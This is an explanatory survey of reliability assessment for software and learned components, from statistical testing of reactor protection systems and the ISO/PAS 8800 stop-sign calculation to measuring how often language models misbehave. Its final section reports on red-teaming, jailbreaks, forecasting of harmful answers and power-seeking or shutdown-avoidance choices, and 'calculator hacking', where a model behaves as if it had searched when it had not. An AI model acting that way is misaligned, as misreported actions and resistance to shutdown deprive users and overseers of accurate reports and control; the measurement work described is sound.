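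Part of the disagreement is about words. In *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)* (2015), an exchange on the same mailing list, Tudor accepted that the environment is almost certainly random but insisted that the software is not and therefore has no "reliability". Littlewood suggested speaking of the reliability of the software and its environment as a pair, which is what a pfd describes. Since Tudor had granted that the inputs are random, his objection that the software is deterministic was weak. The practical objections about state, shared conditions and unknown inputs do not depend on whether the software is deterministic.

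### What each side would accept

Daniels and Tudor accept the Bernoulli model in some cases, such as a safety interlock that keeps no state. Otherwise they would rely on formal methods wherever practicable, backed by testing or simulation, and on service experience with DO-178C. They cite a 2018 trial in which a group at Warwick University planted 48 errors in the requirements and designs of six automotive functions. Human reviewers, a commercial design checker and Modelworks, a formal tool made by Tudor's company, each found all 48. Modelworks also found an error that nobody had planted, and was 60 to 80% faster.

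The trial is good evidence that formal tools can reduce the effort of removing faults. It doesn't show how often the finished functions would fail, because nobody ran them on a sample of driving. It also doesn't show much difference in thoroughness, because all three methods found every planted error.

Littlewood and Strigini would let compliance with DO-178C count towards a numerical claim only if someone showed that most systems built to it had achieved 10⁻⁹ and that the guideline was the reason. The number of successes would then give a rough probability that the next aircraft type will also achieve 10⁻⁹. They expect any such estimate to leave too high a risk of catastrophe over an aircraft type's life, though testing and operation could then reduce that risk. They also point out that citing 30 years of service experience is itself an informal statistical argument.

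Both sides agree that no test can show 10⁻⁹ before an aircraft enters service. Daniels and Tudor weaken their case by applying their objections to systems with modest targets as well, where testing is feasible. Ladkin describes a company whose industrial sensors have had no software-related failure in decades. The software predates IEC 61508, so under the standard's development rules the company would nominally have to rewrite it before using the sensors in a new safety-critical application. That would replace a well-proven program with one that has hardly any operating record. Keeping the old program is the better choice if the new application uses the sensors in the same way, and the company needs statistics to show that.

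### Statistical testing of British reactors

British nuclear practice gives statistical testing a larger role. According to Ladkin, the UK's civil nuclear regulations require statistical evaluation of emergency systems. In his example, a shutdown device detects an abnormal signal that lasts a set time and then issues a single command. Littlewood and Strigini report that scientists and engineers in the industry widely accept the Bernoulli model for reactor protection systems, which are rarely called on and can reset after each demand.

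The trials cover only failures to shut down the reactor when a signal calls for it. A device that shuts down the reactor without that signal has also failed, but Ladkin treats these failures as a rate over time, which needs separate analysis.

At Sizewell B, the software protection system's target of 10⁻³ lies on the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 3. Littlewood and Strigini report that statistical testing eventually demonstrated with high confidence that the system met this target. The testing was separate from the licensing process, so its result added to the other evidence about the software. It used 5,000 simulated demands, which would almost certainly have triggered a fault that the analysts had missed if that fault activated on 1 demand in 500.

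Not everyone thinks the extra evidence is worth the expense. In the 2015 exchange, Tudor called a document from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation "unjustifiably conservative" and said it was likely to make systems too costly. But testing for a pfd of 10⁻³ requires a few thousand demands and a realistic simulator, and without the test nobody would have a measured figure.

### Rules for learned components

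International rules for learned components were still changing in 2026. For cars, the main document is ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification. According to iTeh Standards' *Road vehicles*, it covers an AI system's whole life, including requirements, data quality, testing and the evidence for an assurance argument. Wolny, Vock and colleagues (2025), in *The need for systematic approaches in risk assessment of safety-critical AI-applications*, describe its key deliverable as a safety case that supports a claim of "absence of unreasonable risk". That claim contains no number, so a manufacturer must add one to compare the component with a failure-rate target. ISO (2026) registered proposals for two new parts on 10 February, one on definitions and one on general requirements.

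ISO/IEC TR 5469 covers safety functions in any industry. Because it is a technical report, it describes risks and methods but does not set requirements. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Developers can apply existing functional safety standards to Class I and can supplement them with further methods for Class II. For Class III, no known set of methods reduces the risk sufficiently. A neural network's software libraries may belong to Class I, while the trained model more likely belongs to Class II or III.

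TR 5469 divides the evidence much as IEC 61508 does. Because testing of learned components may be incomplete, most of its advice on verification concerns analysis of the development process and its data. To find faults, developers identify hazards, check that the test data include every situation that could cause one, and check that small variations in the input do not change the result. In a few places, the report also links test size to a probability. For a function that detects people, it advises a large test database whose size and coverage follow from the target failure rate and the confidence interval. A target failure rate of 0.01 at 95% confidence would require 299 independent images without a missed person.

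The two kinds of advice can conflict. To correct unwanted bias, TR 5469 suggests collecting more data on neglected situations or even removing real data to rebalance the set. This helps testers find faults in rare situations, but the test set no longer represents use. Suppose night scenes make up 5% of real use and half of the rebalanced set, and the component misses people in 1% of night images and 0.1% of day images. The miss rate on the test set is 0.55%, but in use it is

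0.05 × 1% + 0.95 × 0.1% = 0.145%.

Here the test set makes the component look nearly four times worse than it is. If the component were worse by day, the test set would understate the risk. Testers can correct the figure by weighting each class by its share of real use, if they have measured those shares.

In August 2026, BSI, the British standards body, still listed TR 5469 as current under the title *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will go further by setting requirements, in Part 1, for use alongside existing functional safety standards, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a German project listing. Part 3, which gives examples, was still a draft when its comment period closed on 10 April 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence* from the Institute for Standardization of Serbia.

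Wolny and colleagues found that neither TR 5469 nor TS 22440 covers safety cases, unlike the rules for cars. They raise a similar concern about European law on machinery and AI, because there is no structured argument for why a product that meets all the legal requirements would be safe. A manufacturer who meets those requirements would still have to measure how often a learned component fails.

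## Safety arguments for learned components

An assurance case for a small conventional program can rest partly on the chance that no dangerous fault remains, but this is rarely possible for a learned component. Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, estimate that data-driven models misclassify between 1 input in 10 and 1 in 1,000 on common tasks, even after developers have applied many of the usual safety measures. A function at SIL 4, the strictest level of IEC 61508, may fail on no more than 1 demand in 10,000. An assessor can assume that such a learned component will fail, and needs to know how often.

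Specifications are also incomplete. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024) describes a "semantic gap" between the function people intend and the one they specify. A reviewer of the stop-sign detector, for instance, has neither a full requirement nor readable code to compare with it. *SoK* (2026), a study of how security products are certified, describes a similar obstacle. Evaluators normally work through a list of claims, but nobody can list a learned component's behaviours, and people discover its typical failures instead of specifying them.

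Sampling, however, is often easier for learned components than for conventional software. Many image classifiers process each image separately, so internal state left over from earlier images matters less. A fleet of cars can photograph 100,000 stop signs, and people can label the photographs.

Schnitzer and colleagues are less optimistic, arguing that a complex environment needs an impractical number of test samples. They would instead demonstrate the absence of known AI safety concerns, such as poor robustness or inaccurate labels. In their case study of a driverless regional train, a team breaks each concern down into requirements that a reviewer can mark as met or not met, such as approval of the design choices by a given number of independent experts. This is a good way to organise the search for weaknesses, but a team that meets every requirement still doesn't know how often the train's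 vision system will fail, and can't find out by testing if sampling really is impractical.

### Two claims instead of one

In 2021, Kläs and colleagues proposed splitting the assurance case near the top into a claim that risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) and a claim that the component meets a quantitative safety target at a stated level of confidence.

Neither claim is enough alone. A component may be the best that anyone can build at a reasonable cost and still miss too many stop signs. It may also meet a lenient target even though its developers ignored a cheap improvement. Kläs and colleagues give the example of a warning that helps operators avoid mistakes that carry very little risk. The target could be lenient, because even a warning that often fails to appear is better than none. Under the ALARP claim, developers must still improve the warning if they reasonably can.

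The target can come from a rule that new technology must not add noticeably to people's existing risk of death, or from a requirement that the system do less harm than the people it replaces. Engineers then use fault trees to work out how much of the permitted risk to allot to the learned component.

Each phase of the component's life supports one claim or both:

| Phase | Risk is ALARP | Target is met |
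|---|---|---|
| Specification | Yes | Yes |
| Construction | Yes | No |
| Analysis | Yes | No |
| Testing | No | Yes |
| Operation | Yes | Yes |

Specification supports both claims because it defines the conditions in which people may use the component, its "target application scope". Developers and testers need this scope to decide what to build and what to sample. During operation, staff can collect failures to improve the next version, which supports the ALARP claim. They can also check that the component is still working within its scope, because the test result does not apply outside it.

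It is hard to say when developers have done enough to support the ALARP claim. Adler and Klaes point out that safety standards don't state how effective each software measure has to be. Developers can instead monitor the results of a measure, such as a search for better training settings, and stop when more effort brings little improvement.

### Validation data and test data

Machine learning developers usually divide their data into three parts. They fit the model to the training data, compare candidate models on the validation data and measure the final model on the test data. Evaluation on validation data is analysis because developers use the results to choose or improve the model, even though it involves running the model on images and counting the mistakes, just as a test does.

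Suppose a team trains 100 candidates, each of which misses 0.2% of stop signs, and tests them all on the same 10,000 validation images. On average, a candidate misses 20 signs. Missing 12 or fewer would put the 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate below 0.2%, and each candidate has about a 4% chance of scoring that low by luck. If the candidates' mistakes are unrelated, there is about a 98% chance that at least one will. The team will choose that one, and it will miss about 20 signs in 10,000 new images.

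Testing the chosen model on images that played no part in choosing it avoids this problem. If the tester draws those images from the component's expected use, the ordinary confidence bounds apply to the model.

### The stop-sign calculation

Kläs and colleagues worked through such a test for the component that detects stop signs. The test must show, with 99.99% confidence, that the probability of the component missing a sign without warning is at most 0.002. The scope is public streets in Germany, and the test set contains 100,000 images of stop signs on those streets.

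A component that misses exactly 0.2% of signs would miss 200 out of 100,000 on average. It would have slightly less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of missing 149 or fewer. Kläs and colleagues therefore require fewer than 149 misses, although 149 would also be acceptable under the exact binomial calculation.

Testing 4,601 images without a miss would support the same claim, but a component with half the permitted miss rate would have only a 1% chance of passing that test. In a test of 100,000 images, the same component would miss about 100 and almost certainly pass.

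So far the calculation assumes that nobody uses the component outside its scope. In practice a driver may cross into France, or the authorities may change the design of the sign. Testers can't sample everything outside the scope, so Kläs and colleagues assume that the component always fails there. If x is the bound from testing and o is the probability of out-of-scope use, the probability of an unflagged miss is at most

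x(1 − o) + o.

With o at 0.0005, x must not exceed (0.002 − 0.0005) / (1 − 0.0005), or about 0.0015. Situations that the test doesn't cover account for a quarter of the permitted risk. If o were 0.002, no test result would be good enough.

The next step gives the component credit for recognising its own doubtful answers. A run-time check might flag an uncertain result so that the car slows down or asks the driver to take over. In the example, the check flags 85 of 200 misses, which supports a lower bound of about 0.30 on the share of misses it catches. Writing d for this bound, Kläs and colleagues get

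x(1 − o − d) + o,

and the test limit rises from 0.0015 to 0.0021.

A satellite position check can also show that the car has left Germany. If half of out-of-scope use happens abroad and the check recognises 99% of those cases, it catches 49.5% of out-of-scope use. The last term falls from 0.0005 to about 0.00025, and the test limit rises to 0.0025. The component may now miss more signs than the original target allowed, because other parts of the system deal with some of the misses.

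Annotators can also mislabel images. If they mislabel 0.1% of them, in the worst case every wrong label hides a miss. Kläs and colleagues assume the worst case because images that confuse annotators are likely to confuse the component as well. They subtract 0.001 from each test limit, so in the basic case the component must have fewer than 64 misses instead of fewer than 149.

| What the calculation includes | Test limit with perfect labels | Test limit with 0.1% label error |
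|---|---|---|
| Testing alone | 0.0020 | 0.0010 |
| Out-of-scope use | 0.0015 | 0.0005 |
| Run-time detection of misses as well | 0.0021 | 0.0011 |
| Location checks as well | 0.0025 | 0.0015 |

Testing on more images narrows the gap between the observed miss rate and the bound, but the 0.001 for label error remains until someone improves the labels. For a target of 0.0001, a label error rate of 0.001 would be ten times too high.

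### Checking the calculation

The algebra contains a small slip. The run-time check catches a share d of the misses within the scope, and the component is within its scope only 1 − o of the time. The formula should therefore be

x(1 − o)(1 − d) + o.

The published version subtracts slightly too much, which favours the component, but with these numbers the limit is about 0.00214 either way.

The label correction matters more. Subtracting 0.001 from the limit of 0.0021 assumes that the run-time check also catches 30% of the misses hidden by wrong labels. Nobody has measured the check on those misses, and they may be the hardest to catch. If we assume it catches none of them, the limit falls from 0.0011 to about 0.0007, or from 0.0015 to about 0.0011 with location checks.

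If the 200 misses used to rate the run-time check came from the 100,000 test images, the component has failed its test, because 200 misses give an upper bound of about 0.0026 and the limit is 0.0021. If the example used about 155 misses instead, with the same share flagged, the component would pass and the check would still get credit for nearly 29%.

Finally, combining several bounds lowers the guaranteed confidence. If each bound holds with 99.99% confidence, two hold together with at least 99.98% confidence and four with at least 99.96%. A tester can restore 99.99% for all four together by making each bound stricter, which reduces the permitted misses in the basic case from 149 to about 144.

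The probability of out-of-scope use is much harder to correct. Kläs and colleagues suggest estimating it from fleet data and expert opinion, with enough pessimism to match the required confidence. It is difficult to see how experts could justify 99.99% confidence about future road signs and drivers' habits. Stating their estimate openly in the safety case is still better than assuming, without saying so, that the probability is zero.

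### Using the same test twice

A team whose component fails the test will want to improve it and test it again. Once the test result has influenced the next model, that model is no longer independent of the test set, and the usual bounds don't apply directly. According to *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026), this happens even if the developers never see the test images, because the scores alone carry information about them.

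Researchers often reuse test data. Organisers of public benchmarks often withhold the official test labels, and *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) reports that researchers then usually tune their models and report results on the same data. For ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they use the validation images as a substitute test set. Sometimes the training data also overlap with the evaluation data. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) reports that Kapoor and Narayanan found this mistake in many fields that had adopted machine learning.

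*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) cites several studies in which reused benchmarks showed less overfitting than the theoretical worst case. One reason is that models trained for the same benchmark tend to make the same mistakes, so 100 candidates offer far fewer than 100 separate chances of a lucky score. This is reassuring for researchers who want to know which of two models is better. But a safety case that claims 99.99% confidence needs an argument for its own test set, which experience with other benchmarks doesn't provide.

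Reusing a test set is safer if the team plans for it. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* describes a method in which evaluators reveal only a decision, not a score, and divide the permitted error among all the possible sequences of decisions. In the simplest case, the evaluators answer only "pass" or "fail" and the team stops at the first pass. By its fifth attempt, the team has learned from the test set only that its first four models failed. For up to ten attempts, the evaluators can therefore allow each one a 0.00001 chance of a false pass and keep the total within 0.0001. In the stop-sign example, this lowers the permitted misses from 149 to about 142. But the evaluators have to keep the failed images from the developers, who would learn a great deal from them.

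### Is the sample a fair one?

A test on 100,000 images can provide much less evidence than 100,000 independent trials. Suppose the images come from videos of 1,000 stop signs, with 100 frames of each, and the component either recognises a sign in every frame or misses it in every frame. The test is then equivalent to 1,000 trials. Even with no misses, the bound at 99.99% confidence would be about 0.009, more than four times the target. Kläs and colleagues list this kind of correlation among the threats to data quality, along with biased collection, but they do the calculation only for label error.

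Stop signs that annotators overlook create a further bias. The test set contains only images that someone has labelled as showing a stop sign, so a sign hidden behind a branch may never be included. To find out how often this happens, someone has to check a sample of the rejected images. Having several people label the same images also helps, although they may all overlook the same sign.

The mix of easy and hard inputs can greatly change a model's success rate. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) gives the example of the language model GPT-4o, which scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. If 90% of a user's questions resembled the first set and the rest resembled the second, the model would answer about 87% correctly. With the proportions reversed, it would answer about 59% correctly. Records of real use would show which mix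 applies, but they have gaps because some kinds of task are rare and the feedback that companies record may be selective.

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) treats a careful description of the input distribution as a key requirement when engineers define where a system may operate. *Operationalizing Assurance Cases for Data Scientists* (2023) presents a Python framework that lets data scientists, who are usually the ones who know how the test data came about, attach evidence about it to an assurance case in the notebooks they already use.

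### When use changes after release

A fair sample can become unfair as towns put up new buildings and people drive new types of vehicle. Kläs and colleagues therefore let the probability of out-of-scope use grow over time. If it rises from 0.0005 to 0.001, the basic test limit falls from 0.0015 to 0.001, and the evidence that was enough for a component to pass last year may no longer be sufficient.

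*CUBICS* (2026) proposes updating the estimate during operation by learning a separate failure probability for each kind of situation. The method was tested in a simulation with eight situations and 5,000 cycles of operation, an average of 625 cycles per situation. By the rule of three, 625 cycles without a failure support a 95% upper bound of only about 0.005 on the failure probability. The method also assumes that the failure probability within each situation stays roughly constant. On a real road, someone would have to find out whether each answer was correct.

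If developers respond to a change by retraining the component, both the model and the data have changed. Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues (2026), in *Learning, Potential, and Retention*, propose three measurements for medical devices that separate the two effects. "Learning" is the improvement on current data, "potential" is the shift in performance that comes from the data, and "retention" is how well the model keeps what it learned earlier. Suppose an old model missed 0.2% of signs last year and misses 0.4% on this year's roads, while a retrained model misses 0.3%. Retraining improved performance on this year's roads, although comparing 0.3% with last year's 0.2% would suggest that it did harm.

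Run-time monitors can warn that use has changed, but testers often can't measure how well they do so. A monitor might compare each new image with the test images and raise an alarm if the new one looks too different. Testers can measure how often it raises false alarms, because they have plenty of images from within the scope. To measure how often it misses a real problem, they would need a representative sample of everything outside the scope, and no such sample exists. Kläs and colleagues recommend using these monitors as a last line of defence but leaving their benefit out of the calculation. Monitors that check satellite position are an exception, because records show how often cars cross the border and how well receivers work.

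### Reliability from robustness and a profile

Counting a classifier's mistakes on a test set ignores how it handles images slightly different from those in the set. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, try to use that information as well when estimating the probability that a classifier gets a random input wrong. This probability is the classifier's pfd if each input is one demand and every error counts as a failure.

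The method divides the space of possible inputs into small cells. For each cell it estimates the chance that an input in use falls there and the share of inputs in the cell that the classifier gets wrong. The failure probability is then

λ = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + … + Opₘλₘ,

where Opᵢ is the probability of cell i in use and λᵢ is the classifier's error rate within it.

Each cell has to be so small that all its inputs have the same correct answer. Dong and colleagues rely on other researchers' finding that pictures of different things in image collections always differ by at least some minimum distance. They estimate that distance from the data and make the cells smaller than it. They estimate the operational profile by spreading a little probability around each observed input and adding up the results. To find the error rate in a cell, they draw random inputs from it and count the wrong answers.

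The method compares each answer with the correct label for the cell, because a classifier can be robust but useless. For example, a classifier that answers "dog" to every picture is perfectly robust, since no small change to a picture alters its answer.

One example comes from a challenge that Siemens Mobility set. The inputs are points in a square, and the classifier must assign each point to the right class. Dong and colleagues divided the square into 62,500 cells. They also tried two other artificial data sets.

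| Data set | Error on test data | Average error over all cells | Error weighted by profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens example | 0.0180 | 0.0030 | 0.0049 |
| Sparse data | 0.0800 | 0.0080 | 0.0083 |
| Dense data | 0.0079 | 0.0047 | 0.0052 |

In the Siemens example, weighting by the profile raises the estimate by more than half, because the most common inputs in use lie near the boundary between the classes, where the classifier makes most of its mistakes.

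The gap between the first and last columns is more worrying. Dong and colleagues assume that their data represent actual use. If so, the error on fresh test data estimates the same probability as their method, yet their method gives figures between 1.5 and 10 times lower. They attribute the low cell averages to the robustness of the classifiers. Small test sets may explain part of the gap, but the method is also biased towards low estimates. Where a cell contains no labelled data, it treats the classifier's majority answer as correct. If the classifier is wrong throughout such a cell, the method records no errors there. An assessor with a fair test set should be cautious about replacing its result with the lower figure.

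The reported 97.5% bound for the Siemens example is 0.004899, barely above the unrounded estimate of 0.004891. The method's formula gives this bound only if 0.000004, reported as the variance, is really the standard deviation. If it is the variance, the bound should be about 0.0088. Neither bound allows for errors in the assumptions.

Photographs have too many possible cells to examine them all. For a simulated underwater vehicle that had to recognise six objects in a tank, Dong and colleagues compressed images of 196,608 values into eight numbers, estimated the profile in that smaller space, and checked the neighbourhoods of randomly selected images. Training the network on deliberately disturbed images lowered its estimated failure probability. For a real ground vehicle that had to recognise five traffic signs, the same kind of training reduced the detection accuracy score from 0.98 to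 about 0.81. The researchers warn that so large a loss can outweigh the gain in robustness.

The method needs seven assumptions, including that inputs are evenly spread within each cell and that the estimates for different cells are independent, which its developers call hard to justify in practice. They doubt, however, that any equally rigorous method works with weaker assumptions. Learning a profile from sparse, high-dimensional data also remains an open problem.

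### Later work on uncertain profiles

More recent research has focused on uncertainty in the profile. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) applies operational profiles to language models, and *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) extends the approach to several models working together. In the 2026 framework, the assessor divides demands into classes, estimates a failure probability for each, and weights the classes by their shares in a log of actual use. A short log doesn't determine the shares exactly, so the assessor bases the final claim on a range of possible shares.

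For the stop-sign component, suppose the miss rate is 0.1% by day and 1% at night. If the log shows only that night images make up between 2% and 10% of use, the overall miss rate is between 0.12% and 0.19%, which is below the target of 0.2%. If the share of night images could be as high as 12%, the overall miss rate might exceed the target, and the team would need a longer log or a better component.

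*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* applies conservative Bayesian inference without using cells. It treats the probabilities of false alarms and misses as two separate unknowns. This separation is useful for road vehicles because a missed stop sign can cause a crash at the intersection, while a car that brakes for a sign that isn't there may be hit from behind. The model still assumes a stable profile.

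### Proofs around chosen points

Much of the research on verifying neural networks deals with local robustness. Given one image, the verifier tries to prove that no change smaller than some distance ε alters the network's answer. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) writes the condition for a network f and an image x as

if ‖x₀ − x‖ ≤ ε, then f gives the same answer for x₀ as for x,

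for every possible image x₀. The proof covers infinitely many images, including any that an attacker might construct within that distance, and no amount of sampling could do the same.

But the proof covers only the neighbourhood of x. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes that designers would ideally want to know about the neighbourhood of every possible input, but that the tools for this can't handle networks as large as local verifiers can. If the neighbourhoods that have both a proof and a correct answer at the centre together contain 0.1% of the images the component will receive in use, the proofs alone show that its pfd is at most 0.999.

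A less demanding approach estimates the share of images in a neighbourhood that change the answer. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (2025) contrasts this with the search for the worst case. The resulting probability may look like a pfd, but it refers to random disturbances of one image. *ProCerDCL* (2026) applies a similar idea to compilers, which convert a trained network into a faster form. It examined 840 combinations of input and compilation method, and in 817 of them certified that the original and compiled networks disagree on fewer than 1 in 1,000 nearby inputs. Each certificate covers only one neighbourhood and one way of disturbing the input. A developer could reasonably conclude that compilation changed little around those inputs, but not that the network fails on fewer than 1 demand in 1,000.

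Local proofs, which show how a network behaves around individual images, can help estimate a failure rate if testers sample those images from actual use. If a verifier finds that the network is both correct and robust on 9,900 of 10,000 sampled images, the testers can put a confidence bound on the chance that it will be correct and robust on the next one.

### Are the two branches independent?

A critic might object that the two branches of the assurance case are not really separate. Construction determines the failure rate that testing later measures, and both branches use the same description of the scope. If the specification omits temporary stop signs at roadworks, the developers won't train the component on them and the testers won't sample them. The omission weakens both claims, and neither branch reveals it.

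Treating the branches as two independent safeguards would be a serious error. An assessor who has a 5% doubt about the ALARP claim and a 2% doubt about the target can't conclude that the chance of both being false is only 0.1%. If the doubts have a common cause, the chance could be as high as 2%.

But the structure proposed by Kläs and colleagues doesn't need the two claims to be independent, because the case requires both to be true. The chance that at least one is false is at most the sum of their individual chances of being false, here 7%, however closely they are connected. The structure separates the claims so that evidence for one can't stand in for evidence for the other. Developers can't use a record of careful construction to make up for a failed test, or a passed test to justify skipping an easy improvement.

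The branches do conflict over the test results. Suppose the component misses 120 of the 100,000 signs and passes. Under the ALARP claim, the developers must examine those 120 images, since some of the underlying faults may be easy to correct. But if they then retrain the component on those images, the measured bound applies only to the old version, and the old images are no longer a fair test of the new one. The developers should still make the correction, but the team then needs a fresh sample or a good argument that the new version is no worse. For a car maker whose fleet photographs stop signs every day, the main cost of a fresh sample is labelling it.

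## Language models and agents: finding bad behaviour versus measuring its rate

A stop-sign detector has one task, and its designers can list the ways it can be wrong. People use a general-purpose language model for homework, medical questions and programming, and as an agent it also runs commands and edits files. Developers worry about many kinds of failure, such as giving dangerous instructions, deceiving the user or acting without permission. Each kind has its own rate, which depends on what people ask, so the same model can have a low pfd in a homework app and a high one in a hospital. A demand may be one query, a whole conversation or an agent's run of several hours.

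### Red-teaming as fault removal

In red-teaming, people or other models attack a model with prompts designed to make it misbehave. Developers then use safety training to make the behaviour less likely. Some also run interpretability audits, examining the model's internal activity for signs of deception or hidden aims. These methods can make a model safer. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI retested it against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals) from earlier rounds and ran new automated attacks. Passing the old jailbreaks shows that the fixes still work, but not how often users will come across a new one.

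If 5% of a red team's attacks succeed, 5% is the failure rate on the red team's prompts, and the rate in real use may differ. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, checked how well such figures predict real use. It used OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts" evaluations, which consist of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave, to predict whether each kind of disallowed content would become more or less common with a new release. In 13 cases the actual rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and the evaluations predicted the right direction in seven of them, about as many as guessing would.

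Adversarial tests may do better at ranking models overall. Petri, a tool from the AI company Anthropic, generates artificial conversations that probe for serious misbehaviour. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) compared published Petri scores for 11 models with the share of each model's replies in ordinary conversations that a judge model labelled misaligned. The two measures ranked 53 of the 55 possible pairs in the same order. Sheahan and Carroll are unsure whether this means that ordinary conversations reveal serious risks, or that common, minor failures drive both scores. Either way, the ranking does not show how often any of the models misbehaves.

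### What 10,000 clean answers leave open

If a model answers 10,000 queries sampled from real use without a failure, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 3 in 10,000 on its failure rate. At that rate, a billion queries would produce 300,000 failures. To support a bound of one in a billion with the same confidence, testers would need to check 3 billion answers and find no failures.

300,000 rude replies in a billion may be tolerable, but even one reply that helps with a weapon may be too many. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate rates too low to measure by sampling.

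### Forecasting rare behaviour

In early work, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimated how often a model that always picks the most likely next token (a word or part of a word) would produce one particular token, given artificial prompts. Jones, Tong and colleagues extended the idea to broader kinds of behaviour in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025).

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same query may get a harmless answer one time and a harmful one the next. Jones and colleagues call the chance of a harmful answer the query's elicitation probability. The average of this probability over the queries in the operational profile is the model's pfd for that behaviour. Testers can estimate a query's elicitation probability by sampling many answers, or calculate the probability of one particular answer from the model's word probabilities. Both methods give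 more information about each query than a single pass or fail result.

Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds, which is roughly the highest that testers should expect among n queries. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and assume that the highest scores follow the tail of a Gumbel distribution, a standard model for extreme values. This leads to

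−ln Q(n) = C × n⁻ᵏ,

where C and k are constants that they fit to the ten highest scores in the test. They then insert a larger n to make a forecast.

Suppose the tenth-highest elicitation probability in a test of 1,000 queries is 0.000001 and the highest is 0.0001. These are rough estimates of Q(100) and Q(1,000). For simplicity, the forecast below uses only these two values instead of fitting the ten highest.

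| n | −ln Q(n) | Q(n) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 0.000001 | Test |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.0001 | Test |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.002 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 0.017 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 2.7 | 0.065 | Forecast |

If the testers sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 queries, they would have at least a 99.8% chance of seeing nothing wrong. Yet the forecast is that a million queries will include one to which the model gives the harmful answer about one time in 15.

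Even if no single query is that dangerous, small probabilities add up. The chance of at least one harmful answer to n queries is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ),

where pᵢ is the elicitation probability of query i. If each of 100,000 queries has a probability of 0.00001, the result is 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on models from Anthropic, where most of them worked. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, another model wrote 100,000 queries asking how to make it. To save computing time, the researchers mostly forecast the probability of one specified harmful answer, or of a key word in it. For comparison, they fitted a log-normal distribution to all the elicitation probabilities instead of concentrating on the highest. The table converts their average errors from a logarithmic scale into factors.

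| Quantity forecast | Error with Gumbel tail | Error with log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 50 times | 250 times |
| Share of queries above a dangerous threshold | 6 to 7 times | 2,000 to 11,000 times |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 test queries | 20 times | 300 times |

The Gumbel forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% when the researchers used 900 queries to predict the result for 90,000. The Gumbel forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal forecasts. An average error of 50 times is large, but the forecasts can still help a developer decide whether to release a model or test it further.

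The researchers also gave a model 100,000 system prompts (standing instructions for a particular application) and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. When no prompt in the test had made the bad choice the more likely one, the forecast of the highest probability of that choice was off by 0.14 on average, hardly better than the log-normal's 0.18. The researchers caution that a model's answers to such questions may not match its behaviour in open-ended work.

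These experiments covered deployments up to about a thousand times larger than the test, but going from 1,000 queries to a billion means extrapolating by a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues expect the trend to continue that far, but nobody has checked. Butler and Finelli's reliability growth calculations for conventional programs depended on the same kind of assumption. The test queries also came from the same source as the "deployment" queries, a model trying to obtain dangerous information. The forecasts therefore apply to queries from that source, much as a fuzzer's discovery rate applies to the inputs it generates.

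### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI sampled conversations that ChatGPT users had held with an existing model, removed identifying information, cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages, and had a new model write the next reply. A language-model grader then checked the replies for 20 kinds of bad behaviour. After the new model's release, the researchers ran the same grader on real conversations with it and compared the rates. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

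Replaying conversations predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with seven for the Challenging Prompts. Most forecast rates were within a factor of two to five of the real ones. For GPT-5.4, the researchers finalized their forecasts before looking at the results from real use, although they had updated the method after the model's release.

However, assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the previous model was about as accurate overall as replay, and took much less work. Replay was closer for only 11 of the 20 behaviours. It was closer for eight of the 11 whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but for only three of the nine whose rates changed less. Replay is therefore most useful when a new model behaves differently from the old one, which is also when developers most need a forecast.

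The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. A fair sample of 100,000 replies would have contained about 35 cases, so chance cannot explain the error. When they replayed GPT-5.4 on its own users' conversations, they found that most of the large errors came from differences between the replay software and the live product. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

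An ordinary confidence bound would not have covered this error, because it allows only for sampling error. An assessor could multiply every forecast by 21, the worst factor among the 20 behaviours. If the errors for a new behaviour came from the same distribution as these 20, the chance of a worse error would be about 1 in 21. That assumption would be hard to justify for a new kind of product.

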